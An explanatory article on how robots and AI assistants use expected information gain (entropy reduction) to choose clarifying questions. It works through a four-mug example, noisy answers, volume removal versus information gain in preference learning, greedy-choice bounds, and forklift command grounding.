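# Entropy Reduction as a Rule for Choosing What a Robot Asks a Person

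## Beliefs, entropy and questions

Entropy reduction is a rule that a robot, or another program acting for a person, uses to choose what to ask. The robot assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures that uncertainty. Engineers have applied the rule to robots that clarify spoken commands, to systems that learn people's preferences and, more recently, to assistants built on large language models.

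In a simple example, a person says "bring me the mug" to a robot in a room with four mugs, A to D. The robot cannot tell which mug the person means, but based on earlier requests, it gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2 and D 0.1. The *task variable*, θ, is the unknown that the robot needs for its task. Here, θ is the mug the person means. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ, in this case the four probabilities above.

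To learn from an answer the robot also needs an *observation model*: the probability it assigns to each answer, given the question and the true value of θ. Suppose the robot asks "Is it A?" and assumes that the person answers truthfully. Then the probability of "yes" is 1 if the person means A and 0 if the person means any other mug. Bayes' rule combines the observation model with the belief. For a question q and an answer y,

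new belief in θ = p(y | θ, q) × old belief in θ ÷ p(y | q)

where p(y | q), the overall probability of the answer, is the sum of the products p(y | θ, q) × old belief over all values of θ. If the person says "no", the products are 0 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. They sum to 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 gives a new belief of 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for D. The answer has removed A and left the other three in their old proportions.

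### Entropy

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p), in bits. An event that was certain carries no surprise, a fair coin's landing heads carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The *entropy* of a belief is its average surprise:

H = Σ p(θ) log₂(1/p(θ))

For the four mugs, the terms are 0.4 × 1.32, 0.3 × 1.74, 0.2 × 2.32 and 0.1 × 3.32, which add up to 1.85 bits. Four equally likely mugs would give 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. A belief that assigns all the probability to one mug has zero entropy.

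Many other formulas are also zero at certainty and largest when all the options are equally likely, but only entropy meets the three conditions that the mathematician Claude Shannon set when he introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities. For equally likely options, it must grow with their number. When someone breaks one choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole must equal the uncertainty of the first step plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second step occurs. These conditions determine the formula up to the choice of unit. Shannon did not rely heavily on this theorem, and he thought the real justification for the definition lay in what one could do with it.

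The requirement about successive choices matters most for questions, because a question breaks one choice into two. Shannon illustrated it with three options of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the same probabilities that B, C and D have after a "no" to "Is it A?". The first choice, between B and the other two, has an entropy of one bit. Half the time, a second choice follows between C and D, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1.46 bits, the same as the formula gives directly for the three options.

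### Expected information gain

Before it asks, the robot does not know which answer it will get. It does have a probability for each answer, from its belief and observation model, and it can work out the belief that each answer would leave. For truthful answers to two possible questions the results are these:

| Question | Answer | Probability of answer | Belief afterwards | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
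|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | yes | 0.4 | A 1 | 0 |
| Is it A? | no | 0.6 | B 0.50, C 0.33, D 0.17 | 1.46 |
| Is it A or D? | yes | 0.5 | A 0.8, D 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Is it A or D? | no | 0.5 | B 0.6, C 0.4 | 0.97 |

The average entropy after "Is it A?" is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits. The robot starts from 1.85 bits, so it expects to lose 0.97. After "Is it A or D?" the average is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.85 bits, and the expected loss is 1 bit. That expected loss is the *expected information gain* of the question:

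gain(q) = H(belief now) − Σ p(y | q) × H(belief after answer y)

with the sum running over the possible answers. The entropy of the current belief is the same whatever the robot asks, so picking the question with the largest gain amounts to picking the one that leaves the least entropy on average. Here the rule picks "Is it A or D?", by three hundredths of a bit, although only "Is it A?" has any chance of settling the matter at once.

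These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the person answers truthfully and the robot hears correctly. If the robot is in a noisy kitchen, its speech recogniser might confuse "yes" and "no" one time in four. The observation model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 if the person means A and 0.25 otherwise, so a "yes" to "Is it A?" raises the probability of A from 0.4 to only 0.67. Even though the mugs, the robot's initial belief and the question are unchanged, the expected information gain falls from 0.97 bits to 0.18.

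### Answers that raise entropy

In the noisy kitchen, a "no" to "Is it A?" leaves the robot with probabilities of 0.18, 0.41, 0.27 and 0.14 for the four mugs. The entropy of this belief is 1.88 bits, slightly more than the 1.85 the robot started with, because the answer made the leading candidate less likely without ruling it out and so brought the four probabilities closer to equal.

A truthful answer can raise entropy even without noise. Suppose the person nearly always drinks from mug A, so the robot gives A a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05. The entropy of this belief is only 0.85 bits. A truthful "no" to "Is it A?" leaves three equally likely mugs and 1.58 bits, nearly double. The answer is still helpful, since without it the robot would have fetched the wrong mug. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, so a robot can be confidently wrong at very low entropy,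 and correcting its belief usually raises entropy first.

The uncertainty about the mug, averaged over the possible answers, cannot rise. Shannon's argument uses two facts about the joint uncertainty of the mug and the answer. It is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties, and it equals the uncertainty about the answer plus the average uncertainty about the mug once the answer is known. Subtracting the uncertainty about the answer from both expressions shows that the average uncertainty about the mug after the answer is no larger than the uncertainty before it. The two are equal only if the answer has nothing to do with the mug, as with "Is it raining?", assuming the weather has no bearing on the choice of mug.

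*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of methods for choosing experiments, presents a second measure of what an answer contributes alongside the difference of entropies. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the answer moves the belief, calculated as the average logarithm of new probability over old, weighted by the new probabilities. For the person who nearly always uses A, a "yes" moves the belief by 0.23 bits and a "no" by 2.74 bits. The "no" is therefore the more informative answer by this measure, although it was a loss of 0.74 bits by the entropy measure. When each answer is weighted by its probability, both measures give an expected gain of 0.61 bits. They always agree on average, so the robot can use either to choose a question, but the choice of measure matters when judging a single answer after the fact.

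The guarantee about averages covers what the robot *expects*, because the robot averages with its own probabilities for the answers. It carries over to what happens only if the model is right. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.85, but people in this house want A only 30 percent of the time. Then "no" comes up in 70 percent of cases, and the average entropy after the question is 0.7 × 1.58 = 1.11 bits, compared with 0.85 bits before. Asking makes this robot less certain on average, which is an improvement because it was overconfident about A.

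### Entropy as a cost

A robot's planner usually compares actions by how long they take, how far the robot must drive and how likely something is to break. Asking a question takes time but moves nothing and brings the mug no closer, so a planner that looks only one step ahead and counts only these physical factors will never ask one.

Using entropy as a cost means adding a penalty to each action for the uncertainty it is expected to leave. Suppose the penalty is 20 seconds per bit. Standing still leaves 1.85 bits, for a total of 37 seconds. Asking "Is it A or D?" might take 5 seconds and leave 0.85 bits on average, for a total of 22 seconds. Driving to the person's desk to see which mug is missing from its usual place might take 30 seconds and leave 0.2 bits on average, for a total of 34 seconds, so the robot asks. If the person is on the telephone and interrupting them adds a query cost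 of 20 seconds, the total for asking rises to 42 seconds and the robot goes to look.

In this comparison, the robot treats a question like any other action. Driving to the desk and speaking to the person both take time and produce an observation, and the robot scores them with the same sum. The only difference is that the observation model for the camera gives probabilities of images instead of answers.

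The weak point is the value assigned to each bit, which the definition of entropy does not determine. The person asked for a mug, and a more concentrated belief matters to them only if it helps the robot bring it. DeGroot (1962) addressed the general form of this problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, which defines the information in an experiment as the expected drop in uncertainty. Uncertainty can be any suitable non-negative function of the belief, including entropy, and the choice depends on what the knowledge is for. DeGroot argued that when the available actions and their losses are known, the losses should presumably determine the function. On that view, entropy is a reasonable stand-in when nobody can specify the losses, but it is harder to defend otherwise.

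### From communication theory to robots

Shannon was concerned with messages and the channels that carry them. Eight years later, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's measure to compare experiments before anyone had run them. He started from a prior distribution over an unknown parameter and measured how much information an experiment should add to it. This is the quantity worked out above for the mugs, with the parameter in place of θ, the experiment in place of the question and the result in place of the answer. Lindley intended it for cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Robotics took the rule from that setting, although a robot sent for a mug does have a decision to reach.

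As Huan and colleagues recount, José Bernardo showed in 1979 that Lindley's measure is the right one when the decision is to report a probability distribution, and the reporter's score depends on the probability given to the truth and rewards honest reporting. Those conditions force a logarithmic score, and the expected improvement in that score is the expected information gain. This describes fairly well what a scientist does when publishing an estimate with its uncertainty. It fits a robot less well, because the robot hands over a mug rather than reporting its distribution.

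Machine learning researchers applied the idea to programs that choose their own training data. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derived three criteria for choosing a learning system's next measurement, each based on a different account of what the information should be about. The statistician Paninski describes a "wide and somewhat scattered literature" on the same principle, with work in machine learning from as early as 1985 and further examples in computer vision. MacKay also warned that all three criteria depend on a correct hypothesis space, meaning the list of possibilities that the learner considers, and that this might prove to be their main weakness. Suppose the person wants a fifth mug, which is in the dishwasher and not on the robot's list. Truthful answers of "no" to A, B and C then make the robot certain that the person wants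 D, so the entropy falls to zero and the robot brings the wrong mug.

For decades, the computation these methods required limited their use. Calculating the expected information gain means working out a new belief for every possible answer, which is trivial for four mugs but takes a great deal of computation for most scientific models. Huan and colleagues describe such criteria as largely intractable half a century ago, and credit faster computers and better algorithms with making them usable.

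Researchers began applying the approach to spoken dialogue between people and robots around 2012. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012) addressed a more general form of the mug problem, which arises because ordinary language is ambiguous and a robot's sensors may detect much less of the room than the person can see. Their method, which they tried on commands to a robotic forklift, estimates how uncertain the robot is about what each phrase of a command refers to. The robot asks about the most uncertain phrase, then combines the command, question and answer in a single probabilistic model.

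The formula has hardly changed since Lindley. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, train language models to play Twenty Questions, in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out what the other has in mind. Part of the training reward is the expected information gain of the model's question, which they define as Lindley did, with each question as an experiment and each "yes" or "no" as its outcome. They have to get the belief from the language model itself, by sampling things the other player might have in mind, rather than from a short list of numbers like the one for the mugs.

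## Expected information gain and the questions it favours

Expected information gain, which compares beliefs before and after an answer, can also be written entirely in terms of the answers. This form makes it easier to see what kind of question scores well.

### The second form

Shannon's argument that uncertainty cannot rise on average split the joint entropy of the mug and the answer into the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy of θ afterwards. One can also split the same total the other way, into the entropy of θ plus the average entropy that the answer still has for someone who knows θ. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

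gain(q) = H(y | q) − Σ p(θ) × H(y | θ, q)

Here H(y | q) is the entropy of the answer as the robot predicts it, and H(y | θ, q) is the entropy of the answer for one fixed value of θ. The sum averages H(y | θ, q) over the robot's belief about θ. Subtracting this average removes the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. The result is the mutual information between θ and the answer.

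If the person always answers truthfully, the mug determines the answer, so the sum is zero and the gain equals the entropy of the answer. The robot can then get the same values as before, 1 bit for "Is it A or D?" and 0.97 bits for "Is it A?", without working out any new beliefs.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that the second form saves a lot of computation when there are many candidate questions. It also makes entropy easier to calculate, because the calculation is over possible answers instead of over θ, which may have hundreds of dimensions. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. They named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because the best question is one for which each possible value of θ gives a confident prediction of the answer, but the predictions disagree.

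### Questions the person can answer

The second term matters once people make mistakes. Suppose the answer to "Is it A?" is wrong one time in ten, whichever mug the person means. The grouped question "Is it A or D?" might be more confusing, because a person who wants A could easily say "no, A" and the robot would record a "no".

| Question | Error rate | Probability of "yes" | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy given θ (bits) | Gain (bits) |
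|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 10% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Is it A or D? | 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Is it A or D? | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

When both questions have the same error rate, the grouped question keeps its narrow lead. But if "Is it A?" has a 10 percent error rate, the grouped question falls behind once its own error rate passes about 10.6 percent. At 20 percent, it yields only 0.28 bits.

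A confusing question scores badly because its answer carries less information about the mug; the formula has no separate reward for easy questions. "Easy" here means only that what the person wants nearly determines their answer. A long or embarrassing question that people answer reliably scores no lower, unless the designer adds a penalty for asking it. The error rates come from the robot's observation model, so if that model is wrong, the ranking may be wrong too.

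### Asking where the answer is least predictable

A simpler rule, *uncertainty sampling*, uses only the first term and selects the question whose answer the robot finds hardest to predict. In the example, it chooses "Is it A or D?" at any error rate, since the odds of a "yes" stay even. It would rate "Is it the greyish one?" equally highly if all four mugs were slightly grey and the person were equally likely to say "yes" or "no" whichever mug they meant. That answer has an entropy of 1 bit but an information gain of zero.

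If every question is equally noisy, the second term is the same for all of them, and leaving it out does not change which question is chosen. Houlsby and colleagues note that this assumption holds for some regression problems, where the simpler rule originated, but fails in classification. There the simpler rule tends to keep choosing cases near the boundary between two classes, where the labels are noisy, because it does not separate noise in the answer from uncertainty about θ.

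Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, tested uncertainty sampling and greedy information gain on simulated people choosing between lotteries. A program offered pairs of lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars and had to work out which of four economic theories a person's choices followed. The simulated people usually chose the lottery their theory rated higher, but they chose more randomly the closer the two ratings were. Over 1,000 simulated people, uncertainty sampling identified the theory significantly less accurately than picking lotteries at random, while greedy information gain did significantly better than random. Anyone chooses almost at random between two lotteries of nearly equal worth, and uncertainty sampling tends to select such pairs.

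### Volume removal and identical options

In preference learning, the robot typically shows a person two motions and asks which is better. Here θ is a list of weights representing how much the person cares about each feature of a motion, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles. The reward R of a motion is the weighted sum of its features. A common observation model gives the probability of choosing the first motion as exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). A large difference in reward makes the choice nearly certain, and equal rewards make both choices equally likely.

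Until about 2019 a popular way to choose the pair was *volume removal*. In Bayes' rule, the products for an answer y sum to p(y | q) before the robot rescales them, so the answer has removed a "volume" of 1 − p(y | q). Averaging over the answers, the score of a question is

volume removed = 1 − Σ p(y | q)²

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a useless question maximises this score. The probabilities of K possible answers sum to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and the score can never exceed 1 − 1/K. It reaches that ceiling whenever all K answers are equally likely. Showing the person the same motion K times makes all the answers equally likely, whatever the person wants. The question thus gets the highest possible score, although its answer says nothing about θ. Its information gain is zero, the lowest possible value. (The printed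 proof squares the probabilities before averaging over θ, whereas the score that the robot computes squares the average. The ceiling is the same either way.)

For questions with two answers, volume removal ranks candidates exactly as uncertainty sampling does, because both scores depend only on how close the two answers are to equally likely. It therefore has the same weakness. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, starting with every speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. Asking "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" splits the range in half, which would be ideal if people could see the difference.

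Suppose the reward of a speed is minus its distance, in m/s, from the speed the person likes best. The options in "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" then differ in reward by at most 0.2, so the person picks the better one no more than 55 percent of the time, and the expected information gain is 0.007 bits. "2 or 8 m/s?" splits the range at the same point, but nearly everyone has a clear preference, and the gain is 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives the two questions equal scores.

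Robots had nevertheless learned from volume removal in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search rather than the score, because the software usually stopped at one of many local peaks, where the question was more informative than the one with the highest score.

### Estimating the gain from samples

No finite list covers all the possible preference weights, so Bıyık and colleagues draw M samples from the belief and use them as the list:

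gain(q) ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ p(y | θ, q) × log₂[p(y | θ, q) ÷ p̄(y | q)]

The sums run over the answers and the sampled values of θ, and p̄(y | q) is the average of p(y | θ, q) over the samples. If every sample gives the same probability to each answer, all the ratios are 1 and their logarithms are zero, so the gain is zero. With two samples, one giving the first motion a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the estimate is 0.53 bits. If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it falls to 0.007 bits.

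The robot can reuse one set of samples for every candidate question. In the 2019 experiments, it searched 500,000 randomly generated pairs of motions this way before each question. This takes computation of the same order as volume removal. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of samples grows. With few samples it is slightly low on average, because a small set understates how much the possible weights differ in the answers they predict.

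### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) reaching past obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 people by drawing a random set of weights for each. Information gain brought the robot's estimate close to the true weights in fewer questions on all four tasks.

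They also tried adding a third answer, "about equal". In their model, two equally good motions draw this answer 46 percent of the time. Identical options then no longer maximise volume removal, because the three answers are not equally likely, and volume removal improved considerably. It still learned more slowly than information gain. The average numbers of wrong answers per simulated person, as Bıyık and colleagues report them, were:

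| Task | Information gain, two answers | Volume removal, two answers | Information gain, with "about equal" | Volume removal, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch (simulated) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Information gain also drew fewer "about equal" answers, such as 6.3 against 11.4 on the linear system. Its advantage in avoiding wrong answers was largest early on, when a mistake misdirects the most later questions. But its questions were only slightly easier than random ones by this count. Much of the contrast in the table therefore comes from how hard the volume-removal questions were. The simulated people also answered according to the choice model the robot assumed, which real people may not do.

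The study with real people used 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each criterion. They did not know which criterion had produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

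People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though the difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. Participants in the simulations then watched one motion optimised for each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the one based on the information-gain weights (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues skipped this comparison for the physical robot because optimising its motions would have taken too much computation. The real-robot results therefore show that the questions felt easier, but not that the robot learned people's preferences better.

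### How good is greedy choice?

All these robots choose greedily, picking the question with the largest immediate gain and ignoring what they might ask next. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Greedy choice is slightly suboptimal even for the four mugs. If answers are truthful, it first asks "Is it A or D?" and always needs one more question, for a total of two. A robot that first asks "Is it A?" finishes after that question 40 percent of the time. Otherwise it asks "Is it B?", and if the answer is again "no", it asks a third question to separate C from D. This plan takes 1.9 questions on average.

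For noiseless answers, the strongest known bound comes from Golovin and colleagues, who show that the expected number of questions under greedy choice is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. For the mugs, p is 0.1, so the bound is 3.3 times the optimum, while the actual ratio is 1.05. Guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of possibilities is also NP-hard, so no efficient method can do fundamentally better in general.

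When answers are noisy, the argument for the greedy rule rests on diminishing returns instead. A measure is *submodular* if adding an item to a small collection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the small one. Suppose the best set of k questions would take the robot G bits beyond what it has already learned. With diminishing returns, the set cannot add more than the sum of what its questions would add separately, so at least one of them adds G/k or more. The greedy question adds at least as much. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k questions at most 37 percent of the original gap is left. Golovin and Krause (2011) trace this result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in 1978.

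*BALAR* (2026) describes an agent that chooses questions by mutual information. It proves that, for one or several users, greedy choice achieves at least 63 percent of the information gain of the best set of k questions fixed in advance. Such a set is a weaker benchmark than a plan that adapts to each answer.

The 2019 paper had claimed a similar guarantee, along with a theorem on when to stop asking. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) dropped the claim about greedy choice. They explained that information gain is submodular but not *adaptive submodular*, a stronger property under which a question's expected benefit can never increase, whatever answers come first. Information gain lacks this property in the example of the person who nearly always drinks from mug A. At the outset, "Is it B?" gains 0.29 bits, since the answer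 is almost certainly "no". After a surprising "no" to "Is it A?", it gains 0.92 bits. Averaged over both answers to "Is it A?", the gain from "Is it B?" still falls, which is enough for the bound against a fixed set of questions but not for one against the best adaptive plan.

### Answers that share a hidden cause

The 63 percent bound requires the answers to be independent given θ, meaning that once the robot knows what the person wants, one answer gives it no further information about the next. Bıyık and colleagues also assume this when they let each answer depend only on the current question and the person's weights.

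Suppose a person faces a robot across a table with a mug at each end, and the robot considers either mug equally likely to be the one the person means. It also considers "left" equally likely to mean the person's left or its own. Asking "Is it the one on the left?" gains no information about the mug, because a "yes" fits either mug equally well. Asking only "Do you mean your own left?" gains none either. Together, the two answers identify the mug. A greedy robot, which considers only the immediate gain from each question, scores both at zero and has no reason to ask either.

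Golovin and colleagues prove that such cases can be arbitrarily bad. Their construction has many objects and a hidden switch with two positions. One question reveals the switch's position. Other questions each reveal one binary digit of the object's number, but the switch determines whether "yes" means one or zero. With 1,024 objects, eleven questions are enough: one for the switch and ten for the digits. A greedy robot that measures entropy over the objects calculates zero gain for each of the eleven, so it asks about the objects one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average. The ratio between the two question counts grows roughly in proportion to the number of objects divided by its logarithm. Greedy choice by the value of information does just as badly.

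Golovin and colleagues also offer a remedy called EC². It considers every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different final decisions, weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities, and asks the question expected to eliminate the most weight. This score is adaptive submodular, so choosing questions greedily keeps a logarithmic bound even with correlated noise. But the robot must list the hidden causes and assign probabilities to them, so EC² does not help with a misunderstanding that the robot's designers never thought of. On the lottery task, a fast approximation to EC² beat information gain when the theories had fixed parameters, but did marginally worse when the parameters were uncertain.

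How much a robot learns by repeating a question depends on whether the person's errors are independent. If it asks "Is it A?" twice, with independent errors 10 percent of the time, it expects another 0.21 bits from the second answer. But a person who has misunderstood which mug is A will repeat the same mistake, so the second answer adds no information. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) studies this kind of persistent noise and finds that greedy information gain is still near-optimal if the possibilities remain sufficiently distinguishable, but fails to find the informative questions if the noise blurs them too much.

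### Preference learning since 2019

Most later work keeps the criterion and changes other parts of the method. Bıyık and colleagues had the person demonstrate the task before the questions began, and proved that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. But poor demonstrations can slow learning. In simulations that chose questions by volume removal, the robot learned the Fetch task more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, because the three concentrated its belief in the wrong place.

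*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses that problem without changing the 2019 criterion or estimator. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. The method detects which features the demonstrations neglected and resets the belief about their weights to near-total uncertainty. It also pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Questions about the neglected features then have the largest expected information gain. In simulation, correcting the belief this way yielded 13.0 percent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 percent more after ten.

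They then tested it on 12 people, with and without a one-sentence explanation of which feature to attend to. Both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, although the robot had been given the correct list of neglected features. The explanation also made questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported. The corrected belief led to better-chosen comparisons but had no measurable effect on workload.

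*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends the criterion from reward models with a handful of weights to neural networks, where the main difficulty is sampling from a belief over so many parameters. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a limit of the criterion in such large spaces. To get simulated preferences wrong no more than 10 percent of the time, a learner needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by mutual information, or 413 chosen by a score that combines mutual information with a focus on pairs near an unresolved preference boundary. The paper's explanation is that mutual information can favour questions about remote regions with little data, where the possible reward models disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

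Information gain can also make a robot look as if it is not learning. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) agrees that the criterion favours options people can tell apart, but notes that it ignores how good those options are. Late in the process, the robot may know quite well what the person likes and still show mediocre motions, because those are the ones it can learn from. Its proposed method, CMA-ES-IG, combines information gain with an evolutionary search that moves the options towards those the person has ranked highly.

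## Choosing which variable's entropy to reduce

The formula for expected information gain works for any unknown θ, and the example with the four mugs had only one. Most commands contain several. When a person says "put the tire pallet on the truck", a robot may be unsure which pallet they mean, which truck, and where on the truck the pallet should go. An answer that settles the truck may tell it nothing about the pallet. The designer therefore has to decide which unknown's entropy to reduce before the robot can use the rule to choose a question, and a poor decision can make the robot ask questions that do not help with the task.

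### From a command to a graph

Tellex and colleagues faced this choice with their robotic forklift. They used Generalized Grounding Graphs, a framework from the group's earlier paper *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. The framework builds a probabilistic model for each command from its grammatical structure. Each phrase has an unknown *grounding*, the thing in the world it refers to: an object for "the tire pallet", a place for "on the truck", and an event for "put", which is the action the robot will carry out. A trained model estimates the probability that a phrase fits a candidate grounding, and the score of a complete set of groundings is the product of these probabilities over all the phrases. The verb's probability depends on the pallet and the place as well as the event, so the graph links uncertainty about objects to uncertainty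 about the action.

The group worked out how to use answers before working out how to choose questions. *Toward a Probabilistic Approach to Acquiring Information from Human Partners Using Language* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a person says "Pick up the pallet", the robot asks "Which one?" and the person replies "The one that has boxes". The robot builds a graph for each utterance and uses a classifier to find phrases that refer to the same thing. It then merges their groundings into one unknown, which has to fit all of those phrases. Before the answer, a pallet of tires matches "the pallet" slightly better, but after it the robot correctly chooses the pallet of boxes.

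To calculate entropy, the robot needs a probability for each possible grounding of a phrase. It cannot score every combination of groundings, since four phrases with ten possible groundings each already give 10,000. It uses beam search, which builds combinations phrase by phrase and keeps only the highest-scoring ones at each step. The robot rescales the scores of the surviving combinations to sum to one and treats the combinations as samples from its belief. The probability that "the truck" means the nearer truck is the sum of the rescaled scores of the combinations that link the two. A grounding that appears in no surviving combination gets a probability of zero, so a narrow beam tends to make the robot more certain than its model warrants.

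### Three metrics for choosing a question

The forklift studies compared three ways to choose what to ask about. In the simplest, *low confidence*, the robot takes its best combination of groundings and asks about the phrase that fits its grounding worst. This method ignores other possible groundings. If there are two identical pallets of tires, "the tire pallet" fits both very well, so confidence is high even though the robot can't tell which one to lift.

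*Referent entropy* handles that case. The robot asks about the phrase whose possible groundings have the highest entropy, and two equally good pallets give a full bit. But a phrase can have high entropy without affecting what the robot should do. Suppose the command is "lift the tire pallet off the ground", and the robot gives one pallet a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Suppose its map also divides the floor into four patches that match "the ground" equally well, and the choice of patch has no bearing on the choice of pallet. The robot would ask about the ground, even though the forklift would do the same thing whichever patch the person meant.

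With *action entropy*, the robot considers each possible question and works out how much uncertainty about its own action would remain on average after the answer. In this example the action is uncertain only because the pallet is:

| Subject of the question | Entropy of the phrase now (bits) | Average entropy of the action after the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "the ground" | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| "the tire pallet" | 0.72 | 0 |

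Referent entropy selects the first row, and action entropy selects the second. Action entropy is ordinary expected information gain with the robot's action as θ. It still counts all differences between actions equally, regardless of the stakes.

### Results on forklift commands

In 2013 the group extended the method so that the robot chose the type of question as well as its subject. They tested it on 21 ambiguous commands and a harder set of 81. They simulated the answers to yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase referred to a particular object, and crowdsourced the answers to open questions.

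On the harder set, the robot identified 55 percent of the objects correctly without asking anything. Asking three random yes-or-no questions raised this to 65 percent, and asking three chosen by entropy raised it to 82 percent. Choosing the questions by entropy therefore accounted for about 17 of the 27 points gained.

When the forklift chose questions using action entropy, it identified slightly fewer objects correctly than with referent entropy but took more correct actions. This is consistent with the robot no longer asking about phrases like "the ground". Object accuracy counts such phrases the same as any other, so leaving them unresolved lowers the score even though the errors have no practical effect. A comparison based on object accuracy alone would have favored referent entropy, which led to more wrong actions.

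Open questions gave no consistent gain on the harder commands, even though a reply such as "the one near the truck" can convey more than a "yes". This is probably because the robot had to understand the reply. In the group's earlier tests, the classifier that matches phrases scored 0.89 out of 1 on commands alone but 0.79 on dialogues with questions and answers. When the group merged groundings in a set of commands, 31 of them changed, but only 13 changed from wrong to right. Simulated yes-or-no answers avoid this problem, so the comparison is biased toward yes-or-no questions.

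### Asking about one thing to learn another

A robot can ask about something other than the unknown it wants to settle. *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to fetch an object from somewhere out of sight in a home. It needs to know the room and then the place within the room, but the person may not remember either. In a preliminary study, ten people watched a video tour of a cluttered house, and then each instructed a robot to fetch eight objects. Of the 80 instructions, only 29 gave the location correctly, while 22 were ambiguous, 16 were wrong and 13 did not mention a location.

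Their robot therefore asks about properties the person probably does know, such as the object's material or whether it is full. For each property, it calculates how much the answer would reduce the entropy over which room the object is in. A glass may be equally likely to be full or empty, which is one bit of entropy, but asking about it is useless to the robot unless full and empty glasses tend to be in different rooms. Once the robot is confident enough about the room, it repeats the process for the object's place within that room.

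The robot simplifies the calculation by treating all possible answers as equally likely instead of using its own belief about them. The guarantee that uncertainty cannot rise on average therefore no longer applies, so the calculated gain can be negative. If no property has a positive gain, the robot guesses without asking.

In *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, Curtis, Kaelbling and Jain (2022) measured how much a robot loses by reducing uncertainty that doesn't matter to its task. Their simulated robot was unsure how a cabinet's drawers and doors moved, and it learned by pulling and pushing them rather than by asking a person. A robot that tries to reduce all of this uncertainty tests every drawer, even if the task involves only one.

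Their alternative samples possible cabinets from the belief, makes a plan for each, and tries every plan on every sampled cabinet. If the same plan succeeds on all of them, the differences between the cabinets do not matter for the task, however much entropy they add. If plans that work on some cabinets fail on others, the robot has a reason to find out which cabinet it faces. The average rewards over 100 runs, on a scale from −10 to 10, were:

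| Task | Standard planner | Planner that also reduces total entropy | Planner that reduces task-relevant uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object on a shelf | 8.62 | 3.91 | 9.02 |
| Open one drawer | 1.30 | 0.34 | 4.22 |
| Open one door | 0.20 | −0.15 | 5.21 |
| Find which door hides a tiger | −0.37 | 3.95 | 2.31 |

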